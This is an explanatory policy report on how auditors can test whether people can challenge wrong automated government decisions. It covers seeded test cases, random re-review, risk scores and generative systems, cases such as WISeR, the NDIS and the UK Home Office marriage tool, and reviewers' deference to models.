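The population should include every refusal, cut, termination and debt, whether software made the decision alone or an official approved it. It should also include applications that the system closed because a form or interview was missing. An agency might not record these as refusals, so the auditor should draw the sample directly from the decision database.

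The pass mark of 120 seeded cases, or 60%, is about what a route achieves when each step works for nine people in ten. This is a modest standard, since a route that barely passes still leaves four in ten wrong decisions uncorrected, and the auditor should raise it over time. As in the test of overrides, the 50 cases without an error reveal reviewers who grant every challenge.

If no more than 6 of the 600 unreviewed decisions are wrong, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 2%. An agency with accurate software could pass this test even if nobody could reach a reviewer, so it also has to pass with the seeded cases. These show whether people would have any protection if the software started making mistakes.

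Before testing begins, the auditor should choose the groups most likely to have trouble, such as people who are deaf, speak little English or have no fixed address. A random sample of 600 would include only about 30 people from a group that makes up 5% of the population, so the auditor should draw an extra 150 decisions for each group. The extra cases count towards that group's result but must not distort the overall rate. Testers with direct experience of the same difficulties should handle some of the seeded cases. With 25 seeded cases per group, the margin of error is nearly 20 percentage points either way, so only very large gaps will be clear. An agency should fail if any group's success rate in the test contacts is below 80%, even if its average is higher.

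A national audit office or ombudsman should run the tests, provided it has legal access to the records. The agency's staff can help set up invented records, but neither they nor the software supplier should choose the cases or score the results. Advice charities can recruit testers and help write realistic cases. If the audit office or ombudsman finds that a real person has received a wrong decision, the agency must correct it straight away.

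The auditor should publish the plan and the pass marks before the first test, so that nobody can lower a mark after seeing the results. The final report should give the number of cases behind every percentage, the results for each step and group, and the estimated number of wrong decisions and the number corrected. It should also list the cases the testers could not complete and explain how the auditor counted them. Without these details, readers will struggle to interpret the results, as patients do when an insurer reports 0%.

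### False cases, cost and staff who spot the tests

A false case in a live system might trigger a fraud investigation, receive public money or take a reviewer's time from someone about to be evicted. The auditor therefore needs written legal authority and a confidential register of every false case. Payments should go to an account the auditor controls, and the agency should remove the cases from its statistics afterwards. The auditor should keep false cases out of queues for urgent medical needs.

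Spreading the 250 seeded cases over a year would add at most about five reviews a week. Agency A's reviewers already handle about 81, so the delay for real claimants would be small. If the law bars false cases from the live system, testers can use a copy of the software with real reviewers. This test would still show whether a correction survives the next automated run, but it would not reproduce the real phone queue or backlog. The auditor would need to measure those with test contacts and case records, then combine the results with the formula.

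Using wrong decisions about real people as test cases, instead of inventing claimants, would be unethical because the auditor would have to watch someone go without money they were owed to see whether the agency noticed.

Cost is also a reasonable concern. Suppose extra samples for three groups bring the number of re-reviewed decisions to 1,250. If two reviewers each spend two hours on every decision, the re-reviews would take 5,000 hours. Adding six hours for each seeded case, one for each test contact and 400 for the documents and records brings the total to about 7,300 hours, or a little over four years of work for one person. At $80 an hour, the plan would cost about $580,000, or roughly $6 for each unfavourable decision. By comparison, Michigan's refunds and lawsuit settlement over its fraud penalties came to more than $40 million.

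Small programmes would pay more per decision, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size. A sample of 250 gives almost the same precision for 12,273 denials as for 4.1 million. A small agency could run the full plan every third year and re-examine 250 decisions in each of the other years, with a wider margin of error.

Staff may also recognise a test, perhaps because an invented claimant has no history with the agency, and then take more care than usual. After the tests end, the auditor can check for this by asking staff to guess which of 50 cases, half of them seeded, were tests. Someone guessing at random would get about 25 right and would reach 35 less than once in 100 tries. If staff get 35 or more right, the auditor should treat the results for seeded cases as an upper limit on how well the route works and make the next set more realistic. Random re-review avoids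 this problem because staff made the decisions before anyone knew which ones the auditor would pick.

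## How the tests change when the system learns from data

Most of the tests so far depend on someone being able to work out why a decision was wrong, which is usually possible with a rules-based system. A person accused of owing a Robodebt could redo the sum on paper and point to the income averaging as the error. The department could then search its records for everyone else whose income it had averaged.

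All of this is harder with a learned system.

### What a reviewer loses

One common type of learned system, the random forest, consists of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that software has built from a different random sample of past cases. Each tree classifies a new case, and the score is the share of trees that classify it as, for example, fraud. A reviewer could follow a case through every tree, but would find hundreds of separate chains of questions, none of which is a legal rule that the software could have misapplied.

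The agency can still give a reason, but it will be an approximation. Explanation software typically estimates how much each fact raised or lowered the score, or fits a simpler model to similar cases. Two of these methods can disagree about which fact mattered most. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) points out that even an accurate explanation may not settle the challenge. The explanation describes how the system reached its result, but the person contesting the result needs to know whether the agency broke a rule.

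The same facts may also get a different score after an agency refits the model to newer data. Generative systems usually choose each word partly at random, so they can produce different results on the same case within minutes.

The system's errors may have no common cause. One woman's score may be too high because her work history happens to resemble that of past offenders, while her neighbour's may be too high because he has had many addresses. Correcting her score would then give staff no reason to check his.

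### Where the contrast breaks down

A rules-based system can be as hard to challenge as one that learns from data if the agency does not disclose the rules. Most of the Australian aged-care tool follows written conditions, but assessors used it for 11 months before the department released information about its funding algorithm.

Some learned systems are easy to recompute. A regression equation with ten published weights is no harder to work through than a benefit formula, and it gives the same answer for the same inputs until someone changes the weights. A reviewer can check the arithmetic but has no statute to consult on why a second change of address should add four points to the score.

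An agency can partly fill this gap by writing down what the system must never do. Aler Tubella and colleagues propose that every contestable system come with a formal list of these constraints, which lawyers and programmers draw up together. Their example is Lufthansa, whose pricing software raised fares by up to 30% after a rival airline went bankrupt. The German competition authority did not accept that the algorithm's autonomy mattered. Lufthansa cleared itself by showing that its cheaper tickets were about to sell out and that each price band was in line with earlier years. Investigators could compare the algorithm's prices with a stated standard, so nobody had to explain the algorithm.

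A benefits agency could similarly require that a missing document never raise a fraud score by itself. Such requirements work best where the law is clear and concerns facts the agency records. They are much less useful for questions such as whether a couple's relationship is genuine.

### Five replacement tests

| Test | Rules-based system | Risk score | Generative system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the case | Recompute the result from the rules in force that day | Put the stored facts through the stored version and expect the same score | Use the stored input, instructions and model version, and expect the same result but not the same words |
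| Change one fact | The result should change only where a rule requires it | See whether the case crosses the threshold | Run both versions of the case many times and compare the results |
| Repeat the run | One repeat is enough, since any difference is a fault | A few repeats, since a difference usually means that the version or facts have changed | At least ten runs per case, to measure how often two runs disagree |
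| Check the reviewer's file | Facts, calculation and rule | Facts, score, threshold and version | Full input, instructions, version and output |
| Compare groups | Error and review rates | The same, including people the score selected for investigation | The same, including people who write in another language or with many spelling mistakes |

The rerun depends on good records. Aler Tubella and colleagues say that reviewers should examine the version that was in use when the agency decided the case, along with the facts it had then. Reviewers cannot do this if the agency overwrites old versions. An agency that rents a generative model may lose the old version when the supplier withdraws it, so its contract should guarantee access for at least as long as people can appeal. A successful rerun proves that the record is genuine, but the decision may still be wrong.

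Changing one fact in a case and rerunning the model shows whether that change would have helped the person, which is often more useful than a list of weights. But testers should choose realistic changes, because a model may behave oddly on a case such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work history. They also need to check for proxies. Even if changing someone's nationality doesn't change the score, the model may still be using travel records as a proxy for nationality.

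Testers can measure disagreement in a generative system by running the same cases repeatedly. Suppose they run 100 stored cases ten times each. In 80 cases all ten runs agree, and in 20 they split seven to three. Two random runs of a split case will disagree about 47% of the time. Across all 100 cases the rate is about 9%, so about one person in 11 would get a different result if the agency ran the case again. As with the chatbot trials, even ten identical runs do not prove that a case is stable. Agencies can reduce the randomness through the model's settings, but a system that gives the same wrong answer every time would then pass this test.

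### One case, worked through

Suppose an agency uses a random forest of 500 trees and stops a person's housing benefit if at least 300 trees classify the case as fraud. A woman whose payments have stopped asks for a review. Her file lists five changes of address in two years, but she has moved only once. Her landlord had renumbered the flats, and the software counted each new number as a move.

| Run | Votes for "fraud" | Payments |
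|---|---|---|
| Original decision, version 3 | 320 | Stopped |
| Same facts, version 3 | 320 | Stopped |
| Same facts, current version 4 | 285 | Continue |
| Addresses corrected, version 3 | 210 | Continue |
| Country of birth changed, version 3 | 316 | Stopped |

The second row confirms that the agency kept an accurate record. A reviewer with only the current version would see 285 votes and might wrongly conclude that the agency's own threshold had never justified stopping the payments. The fourth row shows that the false addresses changed the outcome. The last row shows no sign that her country of birth had a direct effect, but it doesn't rule out an effect through another variable that stands in for it.

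Because new flat numbers caused this error, staff can trace other victims by looking up every building whose flats were renumbered. Learned systems often fail because of ordinary bad data, and the methods for tracing other victims still work in those cases.

The harder case is a woman who really did move five times, to get away from a violent partner. Her data are correct and the model has worked as designed, but the result is wrong. She needs a reviewer who can override the decision. The agency also needs random re-review to estimate how many other people it has wrongly cut off. If it stopped 5,000 people's payments, re-examined 400 of those cases at random and found 60 wrong, it could estimate about 750 wrong decisions, with a 95% interval of roughly 590 to 940. But it would have identified only 60 of the people affected, and would have to read the other 4,600 files to find the rest.

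### When a score selects people but decides nothing

The woman in the example had a decision to challenge, but many governments use scores only to choose whom to investigate, and the people selected may have nothing to appeal.

The UK Home Office uses such a score to sort the marriages and civil partnerships that registrars refer to it. A "red" rating marks a couple for possible investigation as a sham. According to an article from the Legal Action Group, a UK legal publisher, the legal charity Public Law Project took years to learn how the tool worked and sent freedom-of-information requests from 2020 to 2022. An official equality assessment listed eight criteria, but the Home Office blacked out all except the couple's age difference and their shared travel arrangements.

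The charity asked for an internal review of a request it had made in February 2021, and got an answer nearly eight months later. It learned from the answer that the tool was a random forest and that bias in its historical training data was a continuing concern. In early 2023, when the charity was preparing for possible legal action, the Home Office said that the tool now used six criteria, so anyone who had built a case on the old list would have had to start again. The Home Office did not explain when or why the number had dropped from eight, or whether the two disclosed criteria were still in use.

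The equality assessment also suggested that staff did not manually review every red case before an investigation. The Home Office later said that manual review had been compulsory since at least the end of 2021. The review is a useful safeguard, but it happens before the couple can say anything.

Under the Immigration Act 2014, an investigation can extend the notice period before a wedding from 28 days to 70, so a genuine couple can wait six more weeks even if the investigation clears them. A court might review the decision to investigate, but the score may not appear in the letter, so the couple has little reason to question that decision.

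Appeal figures cannot show how often this happens. An auditor can get closer by comparing groups, as in this invented example:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Couples referred | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Rated red and investigated | 500 | 800 |
| Investigations that found a sham | 100 | 320 |
| Genuine couples investigated | 400 | 480 |
| Estimated shams among couples not rated red | 30 | 144 |
| Share of genuine couples investigated | 21% | 6% |

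The fifth row is based on a check of 300 randomly chosen couples in each group who did not get a red rating, which found that 2% of the marriages were shams. A genuine couple in group A is more than three times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B. The 880 genuine couples would not appear in any appeal statistics.

Without the random check, the auditor would know only how often the investigations of red cases succeeded. The tool could also look better than it is if the agency retrained it on those investigations alone, because the data would leave out any shams among the cases it had rated safe. But random investigations intrude on genuine couples, so officials should check existing files first and visit people only if the file raises a real doubt.

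The Home Office could also let couples challenge their selection. It would tell a couple that a score had contributed to the selection, show them the main facts behind the score and give them a week to correct mistakes before their wedding date moved. The Home Office might reasonably worry that this would help dishonest couples prepare, but it could keep the weights secret and still disclose facts the couple already knows, such as their ages and journeys.

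### WISeR and the Medicare patient

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a US programme that began on 1 January 2026, gives people a refusal they can identify but makes the formal appeal hard to use in time. It covers traditional Medicare in six states. Private contractors use AI and clinicians to check requests for services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators.

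Doctors can either ask for approval before treatment or treat the patient first and let the contractor check the claim before Medicare pays. These rules are in the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. If the contractor thinks a request fails the coverage criteria, a clinician must review it before the contractor refuses it. The refusal letter must explain the decision in detail. The doctor can then resubmit the request as many times as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition.

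Medicare's formal appeal rights apply only after the doctor has provided the service without approval, submitted the claim and had it denied. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the same restriction. Someone must therefore risk the cost of the treatment first, and a patient whose hospital won't take that risk can get resubmissions but no independent appeal before the harm is done.

WISeR has one advantage over many learned systems: Medicare's coverage criteria are in writing, so a clinician can apply them to the medical record without knowing how the software works. But CMS does not require a letter to include the software's score or version. If the contractor doesn't keep the score and version in the file, a later auditor will not be able to tell whether the model or the clinician caused a bad refusal.

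The payment method gives contractors a reason to refuse requests. According to Senator Maria Cantwell's *Snapshot Report*, they receive a share of the value of the requests they deny, once they have dealt with all resubmissions. Suppose a treatment costs $10,000 and the share is a hypothetical 10%. A contractor that refuses 100 requests, then approves 40 of them after doctors resubmit, earns $60,000 on the other 60, whether those doctors agreed that the treatment was unnecessary or just ran out of time. CMS adjusts payments for quality and can recoup money, which should weaken this incentive. DLA Piper warns that paying Medicare auditors contingency fees previously led to a large backlog of appeals.

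The first figures on delay come from Washington state. CMS expects contractors to answer within three days, or two in urgent cases. Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the programme, reports that the University of Washington's medical system waited 15 to 20 days on average for answers, and that nearly 100 of its patients were waiting for spinal injections in April. A hospital association's survey of 16 hospitals found that procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight. Hospitals also complained that the contractor's website showed updates only to the employee who had sent the request, so a case could stall when that person was away.

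Cantwell describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired postman. The contractor refused his request for a spinal injection on 4 March. He was in too much pain to leave the house, and his provider turned down his offer to pay for the injection himself. The contractor approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request.

The hospitals would benefit from fewer checks, and one state may not be typical. Still, the reported delays are so far beyond the three-day standard that CMS should be able to confirm or refute them from its own records. The delays do not show how many refusals were wrong. Finding out would require independent doctors to apply the written criteria to a random sample of refusals, including those nobody resubmitted, as the inspector general did for private Medicare plans.

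In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, KFF expects a modest effect in the first year because relatively few patients use these services. Nearly all of the spending is on skin substitutes for wounds. In December 2025, members of Congress introduced a bill to ban the programme. Senate Democrats later invoked congressional review, according to The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny*.

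### Australia's "evaluative determinations"

Australia has passed a law that lets computers make decisions involving judgement, but only by fixed rules. The law changes the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The government introduced the bill on 14 May 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26*, 2026). Parliament passed it on 19 August, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026).

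The law allows a program to make an "evaluative determination", which means exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, their submission for the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) wrote that they knew of no precedent for this in Australian law. New Zealand's new welfare law, from about the same time, is narrower. It is for automating straightforward decisions that need no discretion, according to the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026).

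The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes how a program may make these determinations. The head of the agency that runs the scheme must first publish a decision tree, which sets out the objective circumstances in which the answer is always yes and those in which it is always no. Any other case goes to a human. For example, the software might approve cheap equipment that is on an approved list and fits the person's plan.

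A system like this is rules-based, so a tester could recompute its decisions by hand. The greater risk may lie in software that only recommends an outcome to an official. According to the memorandum, the agency needs no special authority for such software. A program that uses a learned score to recommend refusing a request could therefore fall outside the decision-tree requirement.

According to the memorandum, the law treats the computer's decision as the agency head's own, so people keep the usual rights to have a tribunal or court review it. This contradicts the claim in *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) that the law removes the right of appeal. The agency head may also personally review such a decision, despite a general rule against reviewing one's own. If the ordinary law requires notice of such a decision, the notice must now disclose that a program made it.

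The agency head can also replace a computer's result without waiting for a formal review, and backdate the change to the original decision. Brennan and colleagues objected that the agency head is the only person with this power and is not obliged to consider requests to use it. In a scheme that spends over $50 billion a year, this could leave staff unable to fix an obvious mistake quickly. The memorandum directs people who find an error in the data to the agency's complaints process.

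The government changed the bill during its passage to require the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law*, by Plan Partners, a firm that manages people's funding, lists human review of automated decisions among the Senate's additions. The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) mentions no such amendment. Plan Partners may be referring to the review rights already in the bill.

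A separate change to how the scheme sets funding could limit review more. The government intends to introduce new support plans from April 2027. Staff would interview the person using an assessment tool called I-CAN, which would generate the plan. According to Brennan and colleagues, staff could not amend the plan and could only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. Under the department's consultation papers, the assessment would be an input to the decision, and people could not appeal it separately. A tribunal could order another assessment but could no longer change the plan itself.

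The aged-care tool has a similar problem. By July 2026 the Senate had passed a bill to let human assessors override the tool, but the lower house had not, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

### Three legal answers in Europe

Finland avoids many of these problems by keeping learned systems out of the decision. Since 2023 its Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgement, or an official has already made that judgement. The software must follow processing rules that people have written in advance, based on the law. The person affected must be able to ask, free of charge, for a human to reconsider the decision.

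A Finnish reviewer should therefore always have a rule to check. But authorities cannot let a learned system decide, even where it would be more accurate. This limit applies to the decision itself, so it might not cover a score that only helps officials choose which cases to examine.

The EU's top court has instead focused on what people can find out. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula would not meet that requirement, but it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the outcome, which is much like the changed-fact test.

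The court also held that a company cannot withhold information simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The case concerned a private company, but the data protection rules at issue also apply to public authorities. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can count as a solely automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. The duty to explain may therefore still apply when an official signs a decision that relies heavily on a score.

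Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. People can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most high-risk uses, including many in benefits and immigration, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. It does not entitle people to a new decision, and it does not cover software that follows only human-written rules.

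The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since July has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act, but it depends on a system being high-risk, so it will probably have little effect on benefits and immigration decisions before December 2027.

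### Does an appeal judge need to know how the model works?

There is a good argument that this attention to models is unnecessary, because a tribunal that decides a case afresh replaces the old decision with its own. It must decide whether the claimant is disabled or the couple is genuine, regardless of whether the software made a mistake. A judge who hears from both partners does not need to count the votes of 500 trees. Arguing about the model might distract from better evidence and make the hearing longer and more expensive.

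This seems right for a single case with an appealable decision and good evidence. In a Medicare appeal, for example, the judge can compare the patient's records with the coverage criteria, regardless of how the contractor decided to refuse coverage.

The argument fails when the law makes the model's output the standard. For example, an Australian tribunal that can only order another I-CAN assessment would have to send the person back to the same tool. The argument also doesn't help couples selected for investigation because of a score, since they have no decision to bring to a judge.

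Even a fresh hearing depends on the claimant knowing what to dispute. The woman with the renumbered flats would know to bring a letter from her landlord only if someone had told her that the agency had counted five moves. She needs to know the facts the model used, though not its weights.

A tribunal could test how much this information matters in an experiment with 400 appeals against decisions based partly on a score. A randomly chosen half of the claimants would receive the score, the facts behind it and the results of changing each main fact, at least a month before the hearing. If 110 of the 200 claimants with this information won, compared with 80 of the 200 without it, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 25. Independent experts should check a sample of the rulings in both groups, because a higher success rate is an improvement only if the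 extra wins are correct.

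## Whether reviewers depart from a model that is wrong

The woman who moved five times to escape a violent partner needs a reviewer who can and will override her fraud score. *Deference* is a reviewer's tendency to accept a system's output when it is wrong.

### Why a reviewer might accept a wrong score

Suppose her reviewer opens the file and sees a high fraud score at the top, with her five addresses below it. The score is likely to affect how he reads everything else. The file has 60 pages, his manager expects him to finish four files an hour, and the letter from a women's refuge is on page 41. Upholding the decision takes one click, but overriding it requires a written justification and his supervisor's approval.

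Nothing in the file shows the reviewer that this score is wrong. If the model is right about 95 people in 100, he will usually be right to agree with it, and he will get little practice at spotting its mistakes. Agencies often adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff, then rely on the same staff to catch its errors.

Researchers call extra deference to machines *automation bias*. People may overlook a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow the system's advice despite contrary evidence.

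### What experiments have found

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can judge when an algorithm is wrong, and Green concluded that most research contradicts this. People often reject accurate advice and follow inaccurate advice. In London, for example, police officers using live facial recognition believed its matches were correct about three times as often as they were.

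That evidence is several years old, and some of it comes from experiments with members of the public. Experiments with officials have had more mixed results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. In the first two experiments, members of the public deferred no more to the algorithm than to the expert. But in the second, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

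The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither extra deference to the algorithm nor this selective pattern. The researchers suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had recently come to light, had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but one experiment after the scandal cannot confirm it. The evidence for selective deference here so far comes only from the public. The results also do not prove that people resist wrong advice, because someone who trusts algorithms and experts equally may trust both too much.

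*‘Just like I thought’* reports another kind of selectivity among officials. In an experiment, Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. A reviewer who behaved like this might correct a score that struck him as odd but accept one that confirmed his suspicion of people who move house often.

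Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a paper on college admissions. The paper also describes earlier research in which people trusted an algorithm too little, losing faith in it after seeing it make a mistake even though it still outperformed the human alternative.

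An algorithm's advice sometimes seems to have little influence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. That figure may be low partly because many predictions already matched the advice. In another study, people with advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm.

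### Overrides in working systems

Judges depart from risk scores fairly often. *Man and machine* reports a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score for US courts. Judges who saw its recommendation followed it 70% of the time. Some would have made the same decision without it, so the 70% does not measure how often judges deferred to the score.

Many of these departures may make decisions worse. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release people and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. But one study in the 2026 review found that some judges outperformed the algorithm, which an average across all judges would not show.

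Some of the best evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County's child welfare screening tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners overrode many of the tool's errors, as Green acknowledges. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, the screeners departed from incorrect scores even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. They could also consider the allegations, so reviewers whose files contain little beyond the model's data might do worse.

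Staff can also dislike a system without changing its results. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. It was a points system and not a learned one. Staff interviewed people at a computer and the software gave each entry a score from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch. Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, reports that a question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 fixed answers, and that 33% of people ended up in the third profile, which reduced their chances of getting help. The ministry repeatedly refused to release the criteria to researchers or the public, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*

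AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Counting overrides could not have revealed this, because clerks may leave a result alone when they think it is wrong or have no basis for choosing another. Agencies should ask staff what they think of a system as well as count how often they overrule it.

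### What an override rate hides

Suppose an auditor gives a review team 200 files, 40 of which contain seeded errors. The reviewers change the result in 10 of those 40 files and in 8 of the 160 sound ones. They have missed three-quarters of the errors, although their overall override rate of 9% (18 of 200) might look like a sign of healthy independence.

Two other teams could have the same override rate with very different results:

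| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results changed, out of 200 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Override rate | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Seeded errors corrected, out of 40 | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| Sound results changed, out of 160 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong results left after review | 38 | 22 | 54 |

Team A, the one in the example, reduced wrong results only from 40 to 38. Team C left more wrong results than there would have been without any review.

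Team A has some skill, since it changed 25% of the wrong results and only 5% of the sound ones. But it would do harm if errors were rarer. In 2,000 decisions with 100 errors, it would correct 25 and introduce 95, leaving 170 wrong decisions. At these rates, review reduces errors only if more than one decision in six is wrong. Challenged decisions are probably wrong more often than others, so the same team could be useful on appeals but harmful if it had to sign off every decision.

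This count weights all errors equally. An agency might still want Team A's help if the 95 new errors were small overpayments and the 25 corrections kept people in their homes. But under the whole-route formula, using Team A in the earlier example would cut the share of wrong decisions that get corrected from about 15% to 6%.

### Four tests of reviewers

The auditor can run a seeded-error test in five steps:

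1. Collect files in which the right answer is clear.
2. Plant errors in some of them. Change a fact behind the score in half of these files, and in the other half leave the facts alone and replace the score with a wrong one.
3. Mix the files into the reviewers' ordinary work over several months, with the safeguards for false cases described earlier.
4. Record whether each reviewer changed the result, what they changed it to and why.
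5. Report the share of errors corrected and the share of sound results changed as separate figures.

Noticing the two kinds of error takes different skills. A reviewer may be good at noticing a false address and still accept a bad score when every address is right. Team A's 25% correction rate is based on only 40 errors, so its 95% interval runs from about 14% to 40%. Narrowing the margin to about seven points either way would take roughly 150 errors.

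Seeding too many errors at once could distort the result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations to show that an inaccurate model can make a trial underestimate the influence of the model's recommendations. The simulations assume that judges respond less to less accurate advice, so they do not prove that real judges do. But if reviewers behave this way, a batch with errors in one file in five would make them less likely to follow the recommendations.

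A second test shows whether the model's output causes the mistakes. The auditor sends each file to two randomly chosen reviewers, and only one of them sees the output. Suppose the model is wrong in 100 files and right in another 100:

| Correct decisions by reviewers | Without the output | With the output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 files in which the model is wrong | 70 | 45 |
| 100 files in which the model is right | 80 | 92 |

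Seeing the model's output made reviewers more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If the model were wrong in 5% of cases, showing the output would raise reviewers' accuracy from about 80% to 90%. If half of all challenged decisions were wrong, showing it to the reviewers of those decisions would lower their accuracy from 75% to about 69%. An agency with these results could sensibly show the output to officials making first decisions but hide it from those reviewing challenges.

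The third test uses the software's logs to find how long the reviewer spent on each file and which documents they opened. Suppose that in 20 of Team A's 30 missed errors, the reviewer never opened the document that revealed the mistake. With smaller caseloads, reviewers might catch those errors. In the other 10, the reviewer opened the document and still accepted the score, which suggests deference or a lack of skill. Time spent is an imperfect measure of a review's quality, since an experienced reviewer may find the deciding page quickly and another may leave the file open during lunch.

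For the fourth test, two reviewers separately decide the same 100 files. A high rate of agreement can be misleading if nearly every result is the same. If each reviewer upholds 90 decisions, they would agree on 82 files by chance alone. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers agree on 88 of 100 files, and would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The auditor should calculate kappa once when the reviewers can see the model's output and once when they can't. If agreement is much higher when both can see the output, they may just be following it.

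### Finding the right answer when experts disagree

When a decision follows written rules, an auditor testing the review can usually work out the right answer. In the Robodebt example, the woman's payslips show that she owed nothing, so a reviewer who upholds any debt is wrong. But an auditor cannot prove by calculation that a claimant with a high fraud score is honest.

Later events sometimes show whether a model was wrong, but often only for people the agency took no action against. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court if released.

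Invented cases help because the auditor decides what really happened. But reviewers can only judge the evidence in the file, so the auditor also needs to know whether that evidence is strong enough to show that the model is wrong. As in the test of override powers, the auditor can use the answer that at least four of five independent experts give without seeing the model's output. The experts should come from different backgrounds, because five people with the same prejudice could agree on a wrong answer.

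Suppose the experts agree on 200 of 250 files and split on the other 50. The auditor can keep the 50 as a separate group, because dropping them would make the test easier than the real job. Each of these files can go to two reviewers, one of whom sees a high score and the other a low one. The auditor can then measure, without needing a right answer, whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person, which *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* calls *algorithmic sensitivity*.

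Reviewers also disagree for reasons unrelated to the score, so the auditor needs a comparison in which both reviewers in a pair see the same score. If 10 of the 50 pairs disagree when shown the same score and 25 disagree when shown different scores, the outcome for about 15 people probably depended on a score that the auditor had made up.

### When the reviewer reads a summary

A generative model can mislead a reviewer without giving a score or recommendation. If it summarises the woman's 60-page file and leaves out the refuge letter, the reviewer may not realise there is anything to disagree with.

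To measure whether reviewers depart from a model that is wrong, the auditor chooses 150 files in which one document decides the case and writes a summary of each file that leaves out that document. Reviewers get only the full file in 50 cases, the full file and the summary in another 50, and only the summary in the last 50. Suppose they reach the right result in 40, 25 and 10 cases respectively. The drop from 40 to 25 would mean that many reviewers stopped reading the full file once they had a summary.

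The auditor also needs to know how often real summaries leave out something important. Two people can estimate this by comparing 200 summaries with the original files. If 6% omit a deciding fact and reviewers miss half of those omissions, about 3% of reviews will go wrong for this reason. Linking each statement to its source page would help reviewers catch false statements but not omissions.

### Remedies for deference

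The most promising remedy in Green's survey is to require people to record a preliminary judgment before they see the algorithm's suggestion. He cites studies in which this kind of prompt improved decisions made with an algorithm. With the record, an auditor can also see when reviewers defer to the model. If a reviewer's first judgment differs from the model's in 30 of 100 cases and she switches to the model's answer in 22 of them, the auditor can check how many of those 22 switches were mistakes.

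Having reviewers record their own answer before they see the model's works less well on appeal, because the reviewer already knows that the agency refused the claim. The agency can still hide the score and the model's reasons until the reviewer has read the person's evidence. Some reviewers may enter a careless first answer and wait for the model's. An agency could discourage this by checking a sample of first answers against the file.

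If reviewers had to give reasons for agreeing with the model as well as for overriding it, disagreeing would no longer take extra work. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and Green lists this among the practices that researchers should evaluate. Written reasons can prevent careless overrides, as suggested earlier for aged care, but requiring them only for disagreement gives busy staff a reason to agree. If reasons were required for both, reviewers could still paste the same sentence into every file. The form should therefore ask which of the claimant's evidence the reviewer considered and why it did not change the result. An agency could try this with a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and use seeded errors to see whether they catch more than the other half.

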